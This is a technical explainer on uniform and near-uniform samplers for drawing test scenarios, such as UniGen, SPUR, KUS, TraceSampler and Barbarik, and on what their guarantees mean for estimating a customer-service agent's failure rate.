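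Generators tuned for diversity and validity found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster than untuned ones in the benchmarks. The untuned generators, like the list generator above, gave every option equal probability at each step. The result is evidence against generating inputs that way, but it doesn't show that tuned weights beat a uniform draw over all valid inputs.

For the shop, a uniform draw is a sensible default if the tester has chosen the values so that each scenario deserves about the same attention. Otherwise, weights are better than splitting bands until the frequencies look right, because colleagues can see the weights and dispute them. Weights can also follow the deployment distribution if the shop knows it.

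### Sequences of events

The choice of unit matters even more when a scenario contains several events in a row. Suppose the shop has a short sequence of events instead of a single tool fault. The first call to the payment tool either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, nothing else in the environment varies. If it fails, the second call can succeed, time out or return an error, and the payment record that the agent then looks up can be correct, outdated or incomplete. Of the ten possible sequences, one therefore starts with a successful call and nine start with a failed call.

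A random walk picks among the available events with equal probability at each step. The first call fails in half of its draws, and each of the nine failure sequences has a probability of 1/18. A uniform draw over the ten sequences gives each a probability of 1/10, so the first call fails in 90% of draws. This is useful for testing how the agent recovers from failures, but it leaves few tests of ordinary refunds. In real use, the call might fail once in a thousand times.

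A program can draw uniform sequences one event at a time if it knows how many continuations each state has. Gaudel describes the classical method. Let *L*(*s*, *m*) be the number of ways to continue from state *s* for *m* more steps. When no steps are left, this number is 1 if the sequence may end in *s* and 0 if it may not. Otherwise it is the sum over all states *s*′ that can come next:

*L*(*s*, *m*) = Σ *L*(*s*′, *m* − 1)

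The program then moves from *s* to *s*′ with probability *L*(*s*′, *m* − 1) / *L*(*s*, *m*).

In the payment example, the start has ten continuations and the state after a failed call has nine, so the program makes the first call fail with probability 9/10. Each result of the second call leaves three of those nine continuations, so it has probability 3/9, and each kind of record then has probability 1/3. A sequence that begins with a failed call therefore has probability 9/10 × 3/9 × 1/3 = 1/10. Every other sequence also has probability 1/10, because the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next.

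These probabilities depend on the number of steps left as well as on the current state. Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi use a small circuit to prove that this dependence on the steps left is sometimes unavoidable (*On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)*). The circuit starts in state A and reaches B either directly or through C. It can stay in B for any number of steps, but once it moves to D it stays there. There are seven sequences of four steps, and choosing the circuit's input at random at each step gives them probabilities from 1/16 to 1/4.

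No fixed probabilities can make all seven sequences equally likely. Let *c* be the probability of going directly from A to B, and *d* the probability of staying in B. The sequence that goes straight to B and stays there has probability *cd*<sup>3</sup>, and the one that leaves B at the last step has probability *cd*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *d*). These are equal only if *d* is 1/2, and for both to be 1/7, *c* would then have to be 8/7, which is impossible. Counting continuations works because it changes *d* during the run, from 3/4 with three steps left to 2/3 with two and 1/2 with one.

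The counts can take a lot of memory, since the program needs one for each combination of state and number of remaining steps. Gaudel gives 8,879 states and sequences of 64,000 steps as an example of the limit. A slower version, which stores only some of the counts and recomputes the rest, handled 12 million states with sequences of 8,000 steps.

Systems made of independent parts can be far larger. In *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models*, Denise, Gaudel and colleagues (2006) draw a sequence for each part and then interleave the sequences at random, with probabilities that make the combined sequences equally likely. Gaudel reports successful experiments on models with 10<sup>34</sup> states, though the method becomes impractical if the parts must synchronize at many points.

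Choosing uniformly at each step can make some sequences much more likely than others. Zhao, Wolff and colleagues give the example of two processes that each make five changes to the same number. The changes can happen in 252 orders, each with a different result. A random walk, which is equally likely to pick either unfinished process at each step, gives two of these orders a probability of 1/32 each, but gives 140 of them only 1/512 each. Picking the next process with probability proportional to the number of changes it has left makes all 252 orders equally likely.

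In their second example, each process also changes another number about a thousand times. Almost all orders then lead to the same few results, so a uniform draw over orders hardly ever produces the others. Zhao, Wolff and colleagues handle this with something close to projection. The tester selects the events that matter, and the algorithm makes all orders of those events equally likely while still allowing every order of the rest. In their benchmarks, this exposed more bugs than comparable random methods and needed fewer runs. Testers can also choose a unit other than orders. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes random walks that weight each step by the number of states or transitions it can lead to.

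### TraceSampler

A circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> states, far too many to list a count for each. TraceSampler, a program by Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, stores the counts in decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge identical parts of a table. It starts with the one-step routes between states. To count the two-step routes from one state to another, it multiplies the number of routes to each possible midpoint by the number of routes from it, then adds the products. Repeating the calculation on the two-step counts gives the four-step counts, so eight rounds are enough for 256 steps.

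To draw a sequence, TraceSampler picks the first, middle and last states together, with probability proportional to the number of sequences that pass through all three. It then picks the middle state of each half in the same way, then of each quarter, until it has filled in every step. Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi proved that every sequence has exactly the same probability. If the tester assigns weights to individual steps, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the product of its steps' weights.

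The researchers tested TraceSampler on 102 circuits and eight sequence lengths from 2 to 256 steps, for a total of 816 tasks. Each task was to draw 5,000 sequences within two hours. TraceSampler completed 502 tasks, almost 200 more than WAPS and 350 more than UniGen2, two general samplers that need a formula with a separate copy of the variables for every step. It was the fastest on 446 of the 503 tasks that at least one program completed. The test included only circuits that the researchers had managed to convert to decision diagrams. The conversion failed for another 208 circuits, and UniGen2 couldn't complete any tasks on those either, even with sequences of eight steps.

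Hardware simulations often run for hundreds of thousands of steps, so Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi suggest using ordinary random simulation to bring a circuit into a suspicious state, then sampling the next few hundred steps uniformly. Length would be less of a problem for the shop's agent because customer-service conversations have far fewer events. The bigger obstacle is that TraceSampler needs a complete description of how the system moves from each state to the next, which engineers have for a circuit but nobody can write for an agent built on a language model.

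### Sampling only what the environment does

Mancini and colleagues treat the system under test as a black box and sample only its inputs, including faults in its surroundings. They describe the allowed input sequences with monitors, small programs that read a sequence one event at a time and reject it as soon as it breaks a rule. In one case, an engine fuel controller, a monitor allows only one faulty sensor at a time and requires each fault to end within a set period. Other monitors can add rules, such as requiring a speed-sensor fault 9 to 11 time units after every throttle-sensor fault.

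Combined rules can lead to dead ends. In the shop, the rules might allow only one tool to be down at a time, make every payment outage last at least three events, and require a search outage to begin within two events of a payment outage. A random walk could start a payment outage without breaking any rule and then have no valid way to continue. In the fuel-controller case, up to 91% of random walks would have been useless for this reason.

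Mancini and colleagues remove the dead ends before they sample. Their program starts by treating every state of the combined monitors as safe, then repeatedly removes any state from which no event leads to a safe state, until none are left to remove. In the shop's case, this would remove all payment outages, and a tester who noticed their absence would know that the rules conflict.

The program then counts the possible continuations from each remaining state and uses the counts to number the sequences in alphabetical order, without listing them. To draw one, it picks a random number and works out which sequence has that number. Suppose 400 sequences begin with the first possible event and the program picks 650. It subtracts 400 and looks for number 250 among the sequences that begin with the second possible event. The same method works for sequences of any length. Because every sequence has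 a number, testers can also avoid repeats, divide the work among several computers or, if there are few enough sequences, run them all.

Besides the fuel controller, Mancini and colleagues tried the method on a voltage converter and the autopilot of the Apollo lunar module. Preparing the most demanding set of rules took 837 seconds, less time than simulating 50 runs of the autopilot. After that, drawing a sequence typically took a tiny fraction of a second.

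Testers can uniformly draw tool faults and other events that the environment controls, but they can't draw whole interactions in advance, because the agent decides which tools to call, in what order and when to stop. A sampler that made all possible interactions equally likely would have to choose the agent's actions too, so the test would no longer measure how the agent behaves.

The agent's choices also determine which of the drawn events take place. Suppose one agent passes the customer to a human as soon as a payment call fails. It never makes a second call or looks up the payment record, so all nine failure sequences produce the same run, and 90% of the uniform draws test a single behavior. An agent that retries and then checks the record faces nine different situations in the same draws. The comparison is fair because both agents get the same scenarios, but the tester should record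 both the events the sampler drew and the events that happened.

A more thorough approach is to draw a complete plan, with a reply for everything the agent might do. Denise and colleagues suggest exploring random "tree-like behaviours" for systems that don't always respond in the same way. The number of plans grows quickly. If the agent has two possible actions at each of three steps, and the environment has three possible replies to each action, there are only 27 sequences of replies. But a complete plan needs a reply for each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible histories of actions, so there are 3<sup>14</sup>, or about 4.8 million, plans.

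Without constraints between the replies, the tester never has to write out such a plan, because drawing a plan uniformly is equivalent to picking each reply independently, with equal probability, when the agent acts. Constraints make this harder, because the number of valid continuations depends on what the agent will do next, which isn't known when the reply is drawn. It is simpler to tie each event to a particular call, as the shop already does, and accept that some events will never happen.

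## How near-uniform samplers work and what they guarantee

The shop's simple program, which draws all eight values and discards invalid combinations, is exactly uniform. Larger sets of constraints need more complicated programs, some of which are only close to uniform.

Let *R* be the set of valid scenarios and |*R*| the number of scenarios in it. A uniform sampler returns each valid scenario *y* with probability

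Pr[*y*] = 1/|*R*|

A near-uniform sampler keeps each probability within a factor of 1 + ε of this value, where the tolerance ε is a positive number:

1/((1 + ε)|*R*|) ≤ Pr[*y*] ≤ (1 + ε)/|*R*|

A weaker guarantee sets only a lower limit, for some constant *c* between 0 and 1:

Pr[*y*] ≥ *c*/|*R*|

Authors name these guarantees differently. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* calls the two-sided guarantee "almost-uniform" and uses "near-uniform" for the lower limit alone. Here, "near-uniform" always means the two-sided guarantee.

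A lower limit alone allows very lopsided draws. If *c* is 1/8, the sampler could give 8,099 of the shop's scenarios a probability of 1 in 64,800 each and give the last one the remaining probability, so about seven of every eight tests would be the same. Every failing scenario would still have a known minimum chance of being drawn, which may satisfy a tester who only wants to find bugs, but the sampler would be useless for estimating how often the agent fails. With two-sided limits and ε = 6, no scenario can have a probability above 7/8,100, or about 1 in 1,157.

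The shop's step-by-step generator, which picks the request first, gives cancellations 1.5 times the uniform probability and refunds 0.75 times, so it meets the two-sided definition with ε = 0.5, a much smaller tolerance than 6. But someone had to work out those shares by hand, and choosing one variable first can distort a draw far more, as in Accellera's control-bit example. A near-uniform sampler is proven to stay within its limits for every set of constraints.

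All these definitions allow a sampler to return nothing, as long as the probability of this stays below a fixed limit less than 1. When that happens, the tester tries again.

### Drawing and discarding

Each of the 21,600 combinations is equally likely to be drawn, so the valid ones remain equally likely after the program discards the invalid ones. If a share *P* of all combinations is valid, the program needs 1/*P* attempts per scenario on average. In the shop, *P* is 6/16.

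The share of random draws that are valid can shrink very quickly as a problem grows. Four different numbers in random order have a 1 in 24 chance of being sorted, eight have a 1 in 40,320 chance, and 12 have a chance of about 1 in 479 million. In *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator* (2025), Ziat and Pépin ran a standard draw-and-discard program for two seconds at each of these lengths. The program produced 1.1 million sorted lists of four numbers, 2,191 lists of eight, and none of 12.

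A sampler needs fewer attempts if it redraws only part of a failed draw. In the shop, the constraints link only the request and the order status, so the program can redraw those two and keep the other six values. Ziat and Pépin do this for any problem whose constraints fall into groups that share no variables. If the shares of valid combinations in two groups are *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>, sampling the groups separately takes about 1/*P*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*P*<sub>2</sub> attempts instead of 1/(*P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>). Thirty constraints that share no variables and each exclude half of the combinations would need about 60 short attempts instead of a billion full ones.

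A sorted list can't be split like this, because each number is linked to the next. For such cases, Ziat and Pépin's program, GeGen, divides up the space of possible values. Suppose a price and a refund can each be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars, and the refund can't exceed the price. Drawing both at random gives a valid pair half the time. GeGen can cut the square of possible pairs into four quarters:

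- price above 50, refund below 50: every pair is valid;
- price below 50, refund above 50: no pair is valid, so the program drops this quarter;
- both above 50, or both below 50: half of the pairs in each quarter are valid.

The program picks one of the three remaining quarters and draws a pair inside it. If the pair is invalid, the program starts again by picking a quarter. It now accepts two thirds of its draws. Cutting the two mixed quarters in the same way raises this to four fifths. The draw stays uniform as long as the pieces don't overlap and the program picks each with probability proportional to its size.

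GeGen cuts a piece further only if draws from it fail more often than average. A tester who needs a few scenarios therefore doesn't wait for a long preparation, and the sampler usually gets faster with use. It handles finite and continuous variables. In two seconds it produced 12,421 sorted lists of 12 numbers, while the standard program found none. For continuous variables, uniform means uniform by volume, so the result still depends on the chosen scale. The largest problem in the experiments had 25 variables. Industrial constraint sets can have hundreds of thousands, and the samplers for those start from a formula over true/false variables.

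### Sampling by counting

If a program can count the valid scenarios that remain after each possible choice, it never has to discard a scenario. It picks each value with probability proportional to that count, as in the classical method for drawing sequences of events.

In the shop, each valid pair of request and status has 1,350 scenarios. Refunds allow two statuses and so have 2,700 of the 8,100 scenarios, which means that the program picks a refund with probability 1/3. It then picks "delivered" or "returned" with probability 1/2 each. No constraints apply to the other six variables, so each combination of their values has probability 1/1,350. A particular refund scenario has probability

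1/3 × 1/2 × 1/1,350 = 1/8,100

and a particular cancellation scenario, whose status has to be "processing", has probability

1/6 × 1 × 1/1,350 = 1/8,100

Getting the counts is the hard part. Finding one solution of a formula can take a long time, and counting all of them is believed to be far harder. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) cites Toda's theorem that a single exact count would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems in which finding one solution belongs to one of the easiest levels.

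Counting programs nevertheless handle many practical formulas, because they don't list the solutions. *Fast Sampling of Perfectly Uniform Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Hammoudeh and Theodoropoulos, 2018) describes how they count instead. The program fixes one true/false variable after another. As soon as the values so far satisfy every constraint, it stops fixing variables and records 2<sup>*z*</sup> solutions, where *z* is the number of variables still free. If the remaining constraints fall into groups with no shared variables, it counts each group separately and multiplies the counts. It also stores every count and reuses it when the same constraints recur. In the shop, all six valid pairs leave the same constraints on the other six variables, so the program needs to compute the count of 1,350 only once.

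Achlioptas and colleagues extended such a counter into a sampler, SPUR, which draws scenarios while it counts. To draw one scenario, it finds a candidate on each side of every branch and keeps one with probability proportional to its side's count. It can store and reuse both the candidate and the count. Reusing candidates would be a mistake if the tester wanted 1,000 scenarios, because they would all share the stored values for payment method, tool fault and the other free variables.

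To draw many scenarios at once, SPUR uses reservoir sampling, a method for drawing from a collection that arrives in parts. Suppose the tester wants ten scenarios and the program reaches the six pairs of request and status one after another. The first pair initially fills all ten places. The second pair makes up half of the scenarios counted so far, so it replaces the first in each place with probability 1/2. The third pair replaces the current pair in each place with probability 1/3, and so on up to the sixth, with probability 1/6. Each place is equally likely to end up with any of the six pairs. The fifth pair, for example, enters a place with probability 1/5 and stays there with probability 5/6, so it ends up there with probability 1/6. SPUR fills in the remaining values separately for each place, so the scenarios are exactly uniform and independent of one another.

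### Compiled constraints

SPUR searches the constraints again for every new batch. Other samplers save the result of the search as a graph and draw from that. The best-known such graph is the binary decision diagram. Each of its nodes tests one true/false variable and has two arrows, one for each answer, and identical parts of the diagram share the same nodes. The sampler first counts the solutions reachable from each node, working from the bottom up. To draw a scenario, it starts at the top and follows arrows down, choosing each one with probability proportional to the number of solutions it leads to. Heradio, Fernandez-Amoros and colleagues used decision diagrams in BDDSampler, which is designed for software with many optional features.

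A more general form is deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. It is a graph of "and" and "or" nodes, with single variables or their negations at the bottom. An "or" node's solution count is the sum of its branches' counts, because the branches never share a solution, and an "and" node's count is the product, because the branches never share a variable. In the shop's graph, an "and" node at the top could join a branch for request and status, which has 6 solutions, with branches for the other variables, which have 3, 3, 5, 5, 2 and 3. Multiplying these counts gives 8,100 solutions.

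*Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) describes how a compiler builds such a graph. The compiler takes a variable, works out what the constraints become if the variable is true and if it is false, and joins the two cases with an "or" node. It then repeats this within each case. Once the graph is complete, counting takes time proportional to the graph's size. Counting can still be hard, because the compiler may need a very long time or produce an enormous graph.

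*Knowledge Compilation meets Uniform Sampling* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presents KUS, a sampler that uses this form and passes over the graph twice. The upward pass records the number of solutions at each node. It has to correct for variables that appear in only one branch of an "or" node. In one of the paper's examples, the left branch has 22 solutions but doesn't mention a variable that the right branch uses. That variable can be true or false, so the left count doubles to 44. The right branch has 41 solutions and also lacks one variable, so its count doubles to 82, and the node's total is 44 + 82 = 126.

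On the way down, KUS divides the requested number of scenarios at random between the branches of each "or" node, in proportion to their counts. At an "and" node, it draws a list of partial scenarios from each branch and joins the lists entry by entry. It shuffles lists from "or" nodes before joining them. Otherwise, partial scenarios from first branches would always come first in their lists, and KUS would keep pairing them with each other. Sharma and colleagues prove that every scenario KUS returns is equally likely to be any of the solutions.

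A tester who wants another 1,000 scenarios can reuse the graph. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) explains that a program can also use the graph to fetch any solution by its number, much as Mancini and colleagues do with sequences of events. By drawing these numbers at random, the tester can reproduce the test set from a saved random seed and exclude duplicates. In the shop, about 59 of 1,000 independent draws would repeat an earlier scenario. The tester can also fix some values, such as a timeout of the payment tool, and count or sample only the scenarios that have them.

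*CCDD* (2022) names two representations that make counting fast but were not then known to make sampling fast. The main limitation is size. With 4 GB of memory, Chakraborty and colleagues couldn't build decision diagrams for 18 of their 21 circuits with more than 95 inputs.

### Sampling by random parity constraints

Hashing samplers divide the valid scenarios at random into many small cells, have a solver list the contents of one cell, and pick a scenario from the list. They never examine most of the other cells, and they need neither an exact count nor a graph of all the valid scenarios.

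Random parity constraints define the cells. To make a constraint, the program tosses a coin for each true/false variable to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the number of included variables that are true must be odd or even. On average, half of the valid scenarios satisfy each constraint. Seven constraints therefore leave about one scenario in 128, so a cell in the shop has about 63 scenarios.

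UniGen, the sampler in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, works as follows. The numbers are for the shop with ε = 6, the value used in the published experiments.

1. UniGen computes from ε how large a cell should be. For ε = 6, its formulas give a target of 40 scenarios and accept anything from 26 to 62.
2. It checks whether the whole domain has more scenarios than this upper limit. If not, it lists them all and picks one. The shop has far more, so it continues.
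3. It estimates the number of valid scenarios with an approximate counter. With a probability of at least 80%, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.
4. It works out four possible numbers of parity constraints from the estimate. If the estimate is 8,100, these are six, seven, eight and nine.
5. It draws six random parity constraints, adds them to the tester's own constraints, and has the solver list the scenarios that satisfy all of them. There are about 127, which is too many. It draws a new set of seven, which leaves about 63 and is often slightly too many, and then a new set of eight, which leaves about 32 and usually fits.
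6. It picks one scenario from the accepted cell, each with the same probability. If none of the four numbers gives an acceptable cell, it returns nothing.

The first four steps are necessary only once for each domain. For every further scenario, UniGen repeats the last two with new parity constraints.

#### Why the probabilities stay close together

A scenario in a cell of 30 is twice as likely to be picked as one in a cell of 60. UniGen makes new cells each time, so no scenario is permanently assigned to a small one, but sampling would still be uneven if some scenarios tended to land in smaller cells than others.

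Parity constraints prevent this because they treat any two scenarios independently. Two different scenarios differ in at least one variable, and a coin toss determines whether a random constraint includes that variable. Whatever other variables the constraint includes, this toss gives the two scenarios the same parity half the time and opposite parities half the time. Knowing that one scenario satisfies the constraint therefore gives no information about whether the other does, a property called pairwise independence.

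If a given scenario is in the cell, each of the others is therefore also in it with probability 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of constraints. With eight constraints, the expected size of a cell containing a given scenario is 1 + 8,099/256, or about 32.6, and this is the same for all 8,100 of the shop's scenarios.

Hashing can even make the draw exactly uniform. Suppose the program divides the shop's domain into 128 cells and checks that none has more than 100 scenarios. It picks a cell at random, numbers the scenarios in it, and draws a random number from 1 to 100. If no scenario has that number, it returns nothing. Each scenario has exactly a 1 in 12,800 chance of being drawn (1/128 × 1/100), however full its cell is, and the program returns a scenario 63% of the time. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank proposed an algorithm of this kind in 1998. Checking every cell takes too long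 on larger problems. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried the algorithm on formulas with a few tens of variables, it didn't finish within 20 hours.

Their own sampler, UniWit, checks only the cell it has picked. This saves most of the work but gives up exact uniformity, and the proof yields only a lower limit. Let *u* be the average number of scenarios in a cell, so that |*R*| = *u* × 2<sup>*m*</sup>, and let UniWit accept cells with up to 2*u* scenarios. For a given scenario *y*:

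- *y* lands in the cell with probability 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>;
- if it does, the cell has at most 2*u* scenarios with probability at least (1 − 1/*u*)/2, because the expected size is at most *u* + 1 and a quantity that can't be negative can't exceed its average by much too often (Markov's inequality);
- if the cell is small enough, UniWit picks *y* with probability 1/(2*u*), by drawing a number as above.

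Multiplying these gives

Pr[*y*] ≥ (1 − 1/*u*)/(4|*R*|)

which is at least 1/(8|*R*|) if *u* is 2 or more. Adding this up over all |*R*| scenarios shows that UniWit returns a scenario with probability at least 1/8.

An upper limit also requires that cells are rarely much smaller than average. UniGen's proof uses the fact that random parity constraints assign any three scenarios to cells independently, not just any two. The other scenarios therefore remain pairwise independent once *y* is fixed, and the variance of the cell's size is at most its mean. For a mean of 32, the standard deviation is at most about 5.7. UniGen also rejects cells outside the accepted range, which together with the variance bound gives the two-sided limit for every ε above 1.71. The theorem has |*R*| − 1 in place of |*R*|, which makes almost no difference. The estimate of the count is good enough with probability 0.8,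 and a cell then has an acceptable size with probability at least 0.777, so UniGen succeeds with probability at least 0.8 × 0.777, or 0.62.

| | UniWit | UniGen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of a scenario | 1/8 of the uniform one | 1/(1 + ε) of the uniform one |
| Highest probability of a scenario | No useful limit proved | 1 + ε times the uniform one |
| Chance of returning a scenario | At least 0.125 | At least 0.62 |
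| Number of parity constraints | Searched for again at every draw | Narrowed to four options, once per domain |
| Variables in the parity constraints | Chosen from all variables | Chosen from an independent support |

UniGen's guarantee improves on UniWit's mainly through its upper limit, since its lower limit of 1/7 at ε = 6 is hardly better than UniWit's. UniGen was also 100 to 1,000 times faster on many of the test problems, partly because of the difference shown in the last row of the table.

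The same approach can draw scenarios in proportion to weights the tester chooses. According to *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015), this needs only mild assumptions about how the weights are distributed.

#### What an independent support saves

A random parity constraint includes half of the available variables on average, and solvers slow down sharply as these constraints get longer. To keep them shorter, UniGen randomly selects variables only from an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others.

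The shop's table needs 28 true/false variables, one for the yes/no question about a customer with the same name and one for each value in the other seven rows. Exactly one value in each of those seven rows is true. A request that isn't a refund, an exchange or a cancellation must be an address change, so the variable for address changes isn't needed. Leaving out one variable from each of the seven rows gives an independent support of 21 variables and shortens the average parity constraint from 14 variables to between 10 and 11.

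The savings are much larger when a formula has many helper variables. The largest problem in the UniGen experiments had 486,193 variables but an independent support of only 31 variables, so an average parity constraint had about 16 variables instead of 243,000. UniWit, which used all the variables, produced no solutions in 20 hours.

The shorter constraints don't weaken the guarantee, because two different solutions always differ somewhere in the independent support. Coin tosses for those variables alone therefore separate the two solutions half the time. The support doesn't have to be the smallest possible, and whoever wrote the constraints can often tell which variables belong in it. An algorithm called MIS also searches for a small support automatically. Meel reports that it shortened parity constraints by up to a factor of about 100.

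### What the tolerance means for a failure rate

The measured failure rate of an agent depends on the sampler, because it is the sum of the probabilities with which the sampler draws the failing scenarios. If each of these probabilities is within a factor of 1 + ε of the uniform one, so is their sum. Let *p* be the share of valid scenarios in which the agent fails, and *q* the failure rate that a tester would measure with an unlimited number of draws. Then

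*p*/(1 + ε) ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + ε)*p*

SPUR and KUS draw exactly uniformly, so their *q* equals *p*. At UniGen's published setting of ε = 6, a true failure rate of 1% could appear as anything from 0.14% to 7%. The same limits apply to the pass rate, so an agent that fails half of the scenarios could have a measured failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Drawing more scenarios brings the measured rate closer to *q*, but it doesn't narrow this range, because *q* itself may be far from *p*. A tester would need a *q* below 0.14% to claim from the theorem alone that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

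Comparisons between agents have the same problem. If one agent fails in 1% of scenarios and another in 5%, the sampler could oversample the first agent's failures and undersample the second's, giving measured rates of 7% and 0.7%. The ranking can't reverse like this if the second agent fails in every scenario where the first does, since both are tested on the same distribution.

The guarantee is more useful for finding faults. The shop's agent pays the wrong customer in 1 of 300 scenarios, so about 900 uniform draws have a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. With a near-uniform sampler at ε = 6, each draw has at least a 1 in 2,100 chance of triggering it, so at most about 6,300 independent draws are needed for the same 95% chance.

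Lowering ε quickly increases the computation needed for each draw. At ε = 2, UniGen's formulas raise the target size of a cell from 40 scenarios to about 1,000, and the solver has to list a cell of that size for every draw. Even then, a true failure rate of 1% could appear as anything from 0.33% to 3%.

These ranges are worst cases. For a 1% failure rate to look like 7%, the sampler would have to favor exactly the scenarios in which the agent fails, and random parity constraints have no obvious connection with an agent's mistakes. UniGen's output looked almost exactly uniform on the problems where its developers could check. But the theorem only bounds how far the sampler can be from uniform, and doesn't give the actual distance on a particular domain.

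The theorem's limits apply to all attempts, including those that return nothing, but a tester ignores these and tries again. This raises the probability of every scenario by the same factor. If only 62% of attempts succeeded, the upper end of the range for a true probability of 1% would rise from 7% to about 11%. In the published experiments, nearly all attempts succeeded, so the correction was negligible.

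The theorem also assumes that the solver always finishes, but in the experiments it had 2,500 seconds to list a cell. If it ran out of time, UniGen drew new parity constraints and tried again. Scenarios that tend to land in cells that are hard to list could therefore come up too rarely, and the theorem doesn't bound this bias.

#### Draws in batches

UniGen uses new parity constraints for every scenario, so its draws are independent except that they share one estimate of the count. However, it has a solver list dozens of scenarios and then keeps only one, which is wasteful. *On Parallel Scalable Uniform SAT Witness Generation* (Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues, 2015) presents a later version, UniGen2, which keeps several scenarios from each cell. At ε = 16, its formulas give batches of 11. This made it about ten times faster per scenario than UniGen. Several computers can also produce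 batches at the same time without communicating.

The scenarios in a batch aren't independent, because they all satisfy the same random parity constraints and no two are identical. Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues replace independence with a weaker condition, in which the probability of each event stays between two fixed limits even when the outcomes of all the others are known. They prove that UniGen2 is almost as good as UniGen for finding bugs. The lowest tolerance UniGen2 allows is 6.84, compared with 1.71 for UniGen.

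Estimating a failure rate takes more care, because the textbook margin of error assumes independent draws, and 1,100 scenarios in 100 batches may contain less information than 1,100 separate draws. The tester can keep only one scenario from each cell, which gives up the gain in speed, or calculate the failure rate within each batch and base the margin of error on how much the 100 rates vary.

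## How uniform sampler programs are in practice, and how large a domain they can handle

The theorems about SPUR, KUS and UniGen apply to the algorithms, but a mistake in programming them can make the draws uneven even when the proof is correct. Several of the fastest samplers have no proof. Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* that samplers should be judged by their output, as engineers already judge random number generators.

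### Counting how often each scenario comes up

The simplest check is to draw many scenarios and count how often each valid one comes up. For each valid scenario, Pearson's chi-squared test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count, then adds up these values. A large total means the draws are very uneven. The p-value is the probability that a truly uniform sampler would produce a total at least this large. Testers reject the sampler if the p-value is below a threshold such as 1%.

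UniGen's developers tested it on small problems by counting how often it drew each solution. Meel describes a formula with 16,384 solutions, from which UniGen and an exactly uniform sampler each drew four million samples, an average of about 244 per solution. The two sets of counts were almost indistinguishable.

The chi-squared test is reliable only if each scenario is expected to be drawn at least five times. The shop's 8,100 scenarios therefore require 40,500 draws, which take a moment. A domain with 2<sup>50</sup> scenarios would require more than five million billion draws, which would take almost 180 years at a million draws per second.

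Five draws per scenario are also too few to detect small flaws. Suppose a sampler never draws the shop's 27 failing scenarios and is uniform over the rest. With 40,500 draws and a threshold of 1%, the test would miss this flaw about nine times out of ten. With 100 draws per scenario, or 810,000 in total, it would almost always detect it.

For large domains, checking a sampler's uniformity from its output alone takes too many draws, however the output is analyzed. *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) cites a proof that any test that looks only at a sampler's draws needs a number of draws that grows with the square root of the number of solutions. The paper's largest test problems had about 2<sup>90</sup> solutions, and the square root of that is about 35 trillion.

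### Barbarik

Chakraborty and Meel's own test, Barbarik, avoids this limit by changing the constraints as well as looking at the draws. It works like this:

1. Barbarik takes one scenario from the sampler under test and one from another sampler that the tester trusts to be uniform.
2. It adds constraints that rule out every scenario except these two.
3. It has the sampler under test draw many times from what is left, and checks whether each of the two comes up about half the time.
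4. It repeats this with new pairs and rejects the sampler as soon as one pair is too lopsided.

If a sampler is uneven, the scenario it draws is probably one it produces too often, while the trusted sampler has a good chance of drawing one that the uneven sampler produces too rarely. Checking the pair is like checking whether a coin is fair, and the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the domain. For example, if a sampler draws one scenario with probability 1 in 5,400 and another with probability 1 in 10,800, and keeps this ratio when only those two remain, the first comes up two thirds of the time, which a few hundred draws are enough to detect.

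A sampler might treat a formula with only two solutions as a special case, though. When there are few solutions, UniGen lists them all and picks one at random, so it would return any two solutions equally often. Barbarik therefore adds helper variables that give each of the two scenarios the same large number of solutions, in a way meant to keep the new formula similar in structure to the original.

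Chakraborty and Meel tried Barbarik on three samplers and 101 formulas. On every formula, it accepted UniGen2 after 1,729,750 draws and rejected QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler (STS) after at most 250 draws each. Neither of the rejected samplers has a proof of near-uniformity. Earlier statistical tests with tens of thousands of draws had failed to tell the three samplers apart.

#### What acceptance means

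Barbarik measures a sampler's distance from uniform by adding up, over all valid scenarios, the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the uniform one. The distance is 0 for a uniform sampler and can't exceed 2. In these experiments, Barbarik had to have at least a 90% chance of accepting any sampler whose probabilities were all within 60% of the uniform one, and at least a 90% chance of rejecting any sampler at a distance of 0.9 or more. It could accept or reject samplers that met neither condition.

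Barbarik may therefore accept a sampler with serious flaws. A sampler that never draws 40% of the valid scenarios and is uniform over the rest has a distance of 0.8, so Barbarik isn't guaranteed to reject it. One that never draws the shop's 27 failing scenarios has a distance of less than 0.01.

The guarantee of rejection also depends on the assumption that the ratio between two scenarios' probabilities stays the same when only those two remain. The shop's step-by-step generator breaks this assumption. It makes cancellations too common because it picks the request first, with equal probability for each option. If only one cancellation and one refund remain, it still picks the request first, so each has a probability of one half. If both are refunds, it chooses between them at the next variable where they differ, again with equal probability. Barbarik would therefore find the two scenarios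 in every pair equally likely, although some scenarios are twice as likely as others in the full domain.

A rejection is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the assumption. A sampler that is uniform on every formula returns any two scenarios equally often, so one that returns either scenario much more often than the other isn't uniform, apart from a small risk that the imbalance arose by chance.

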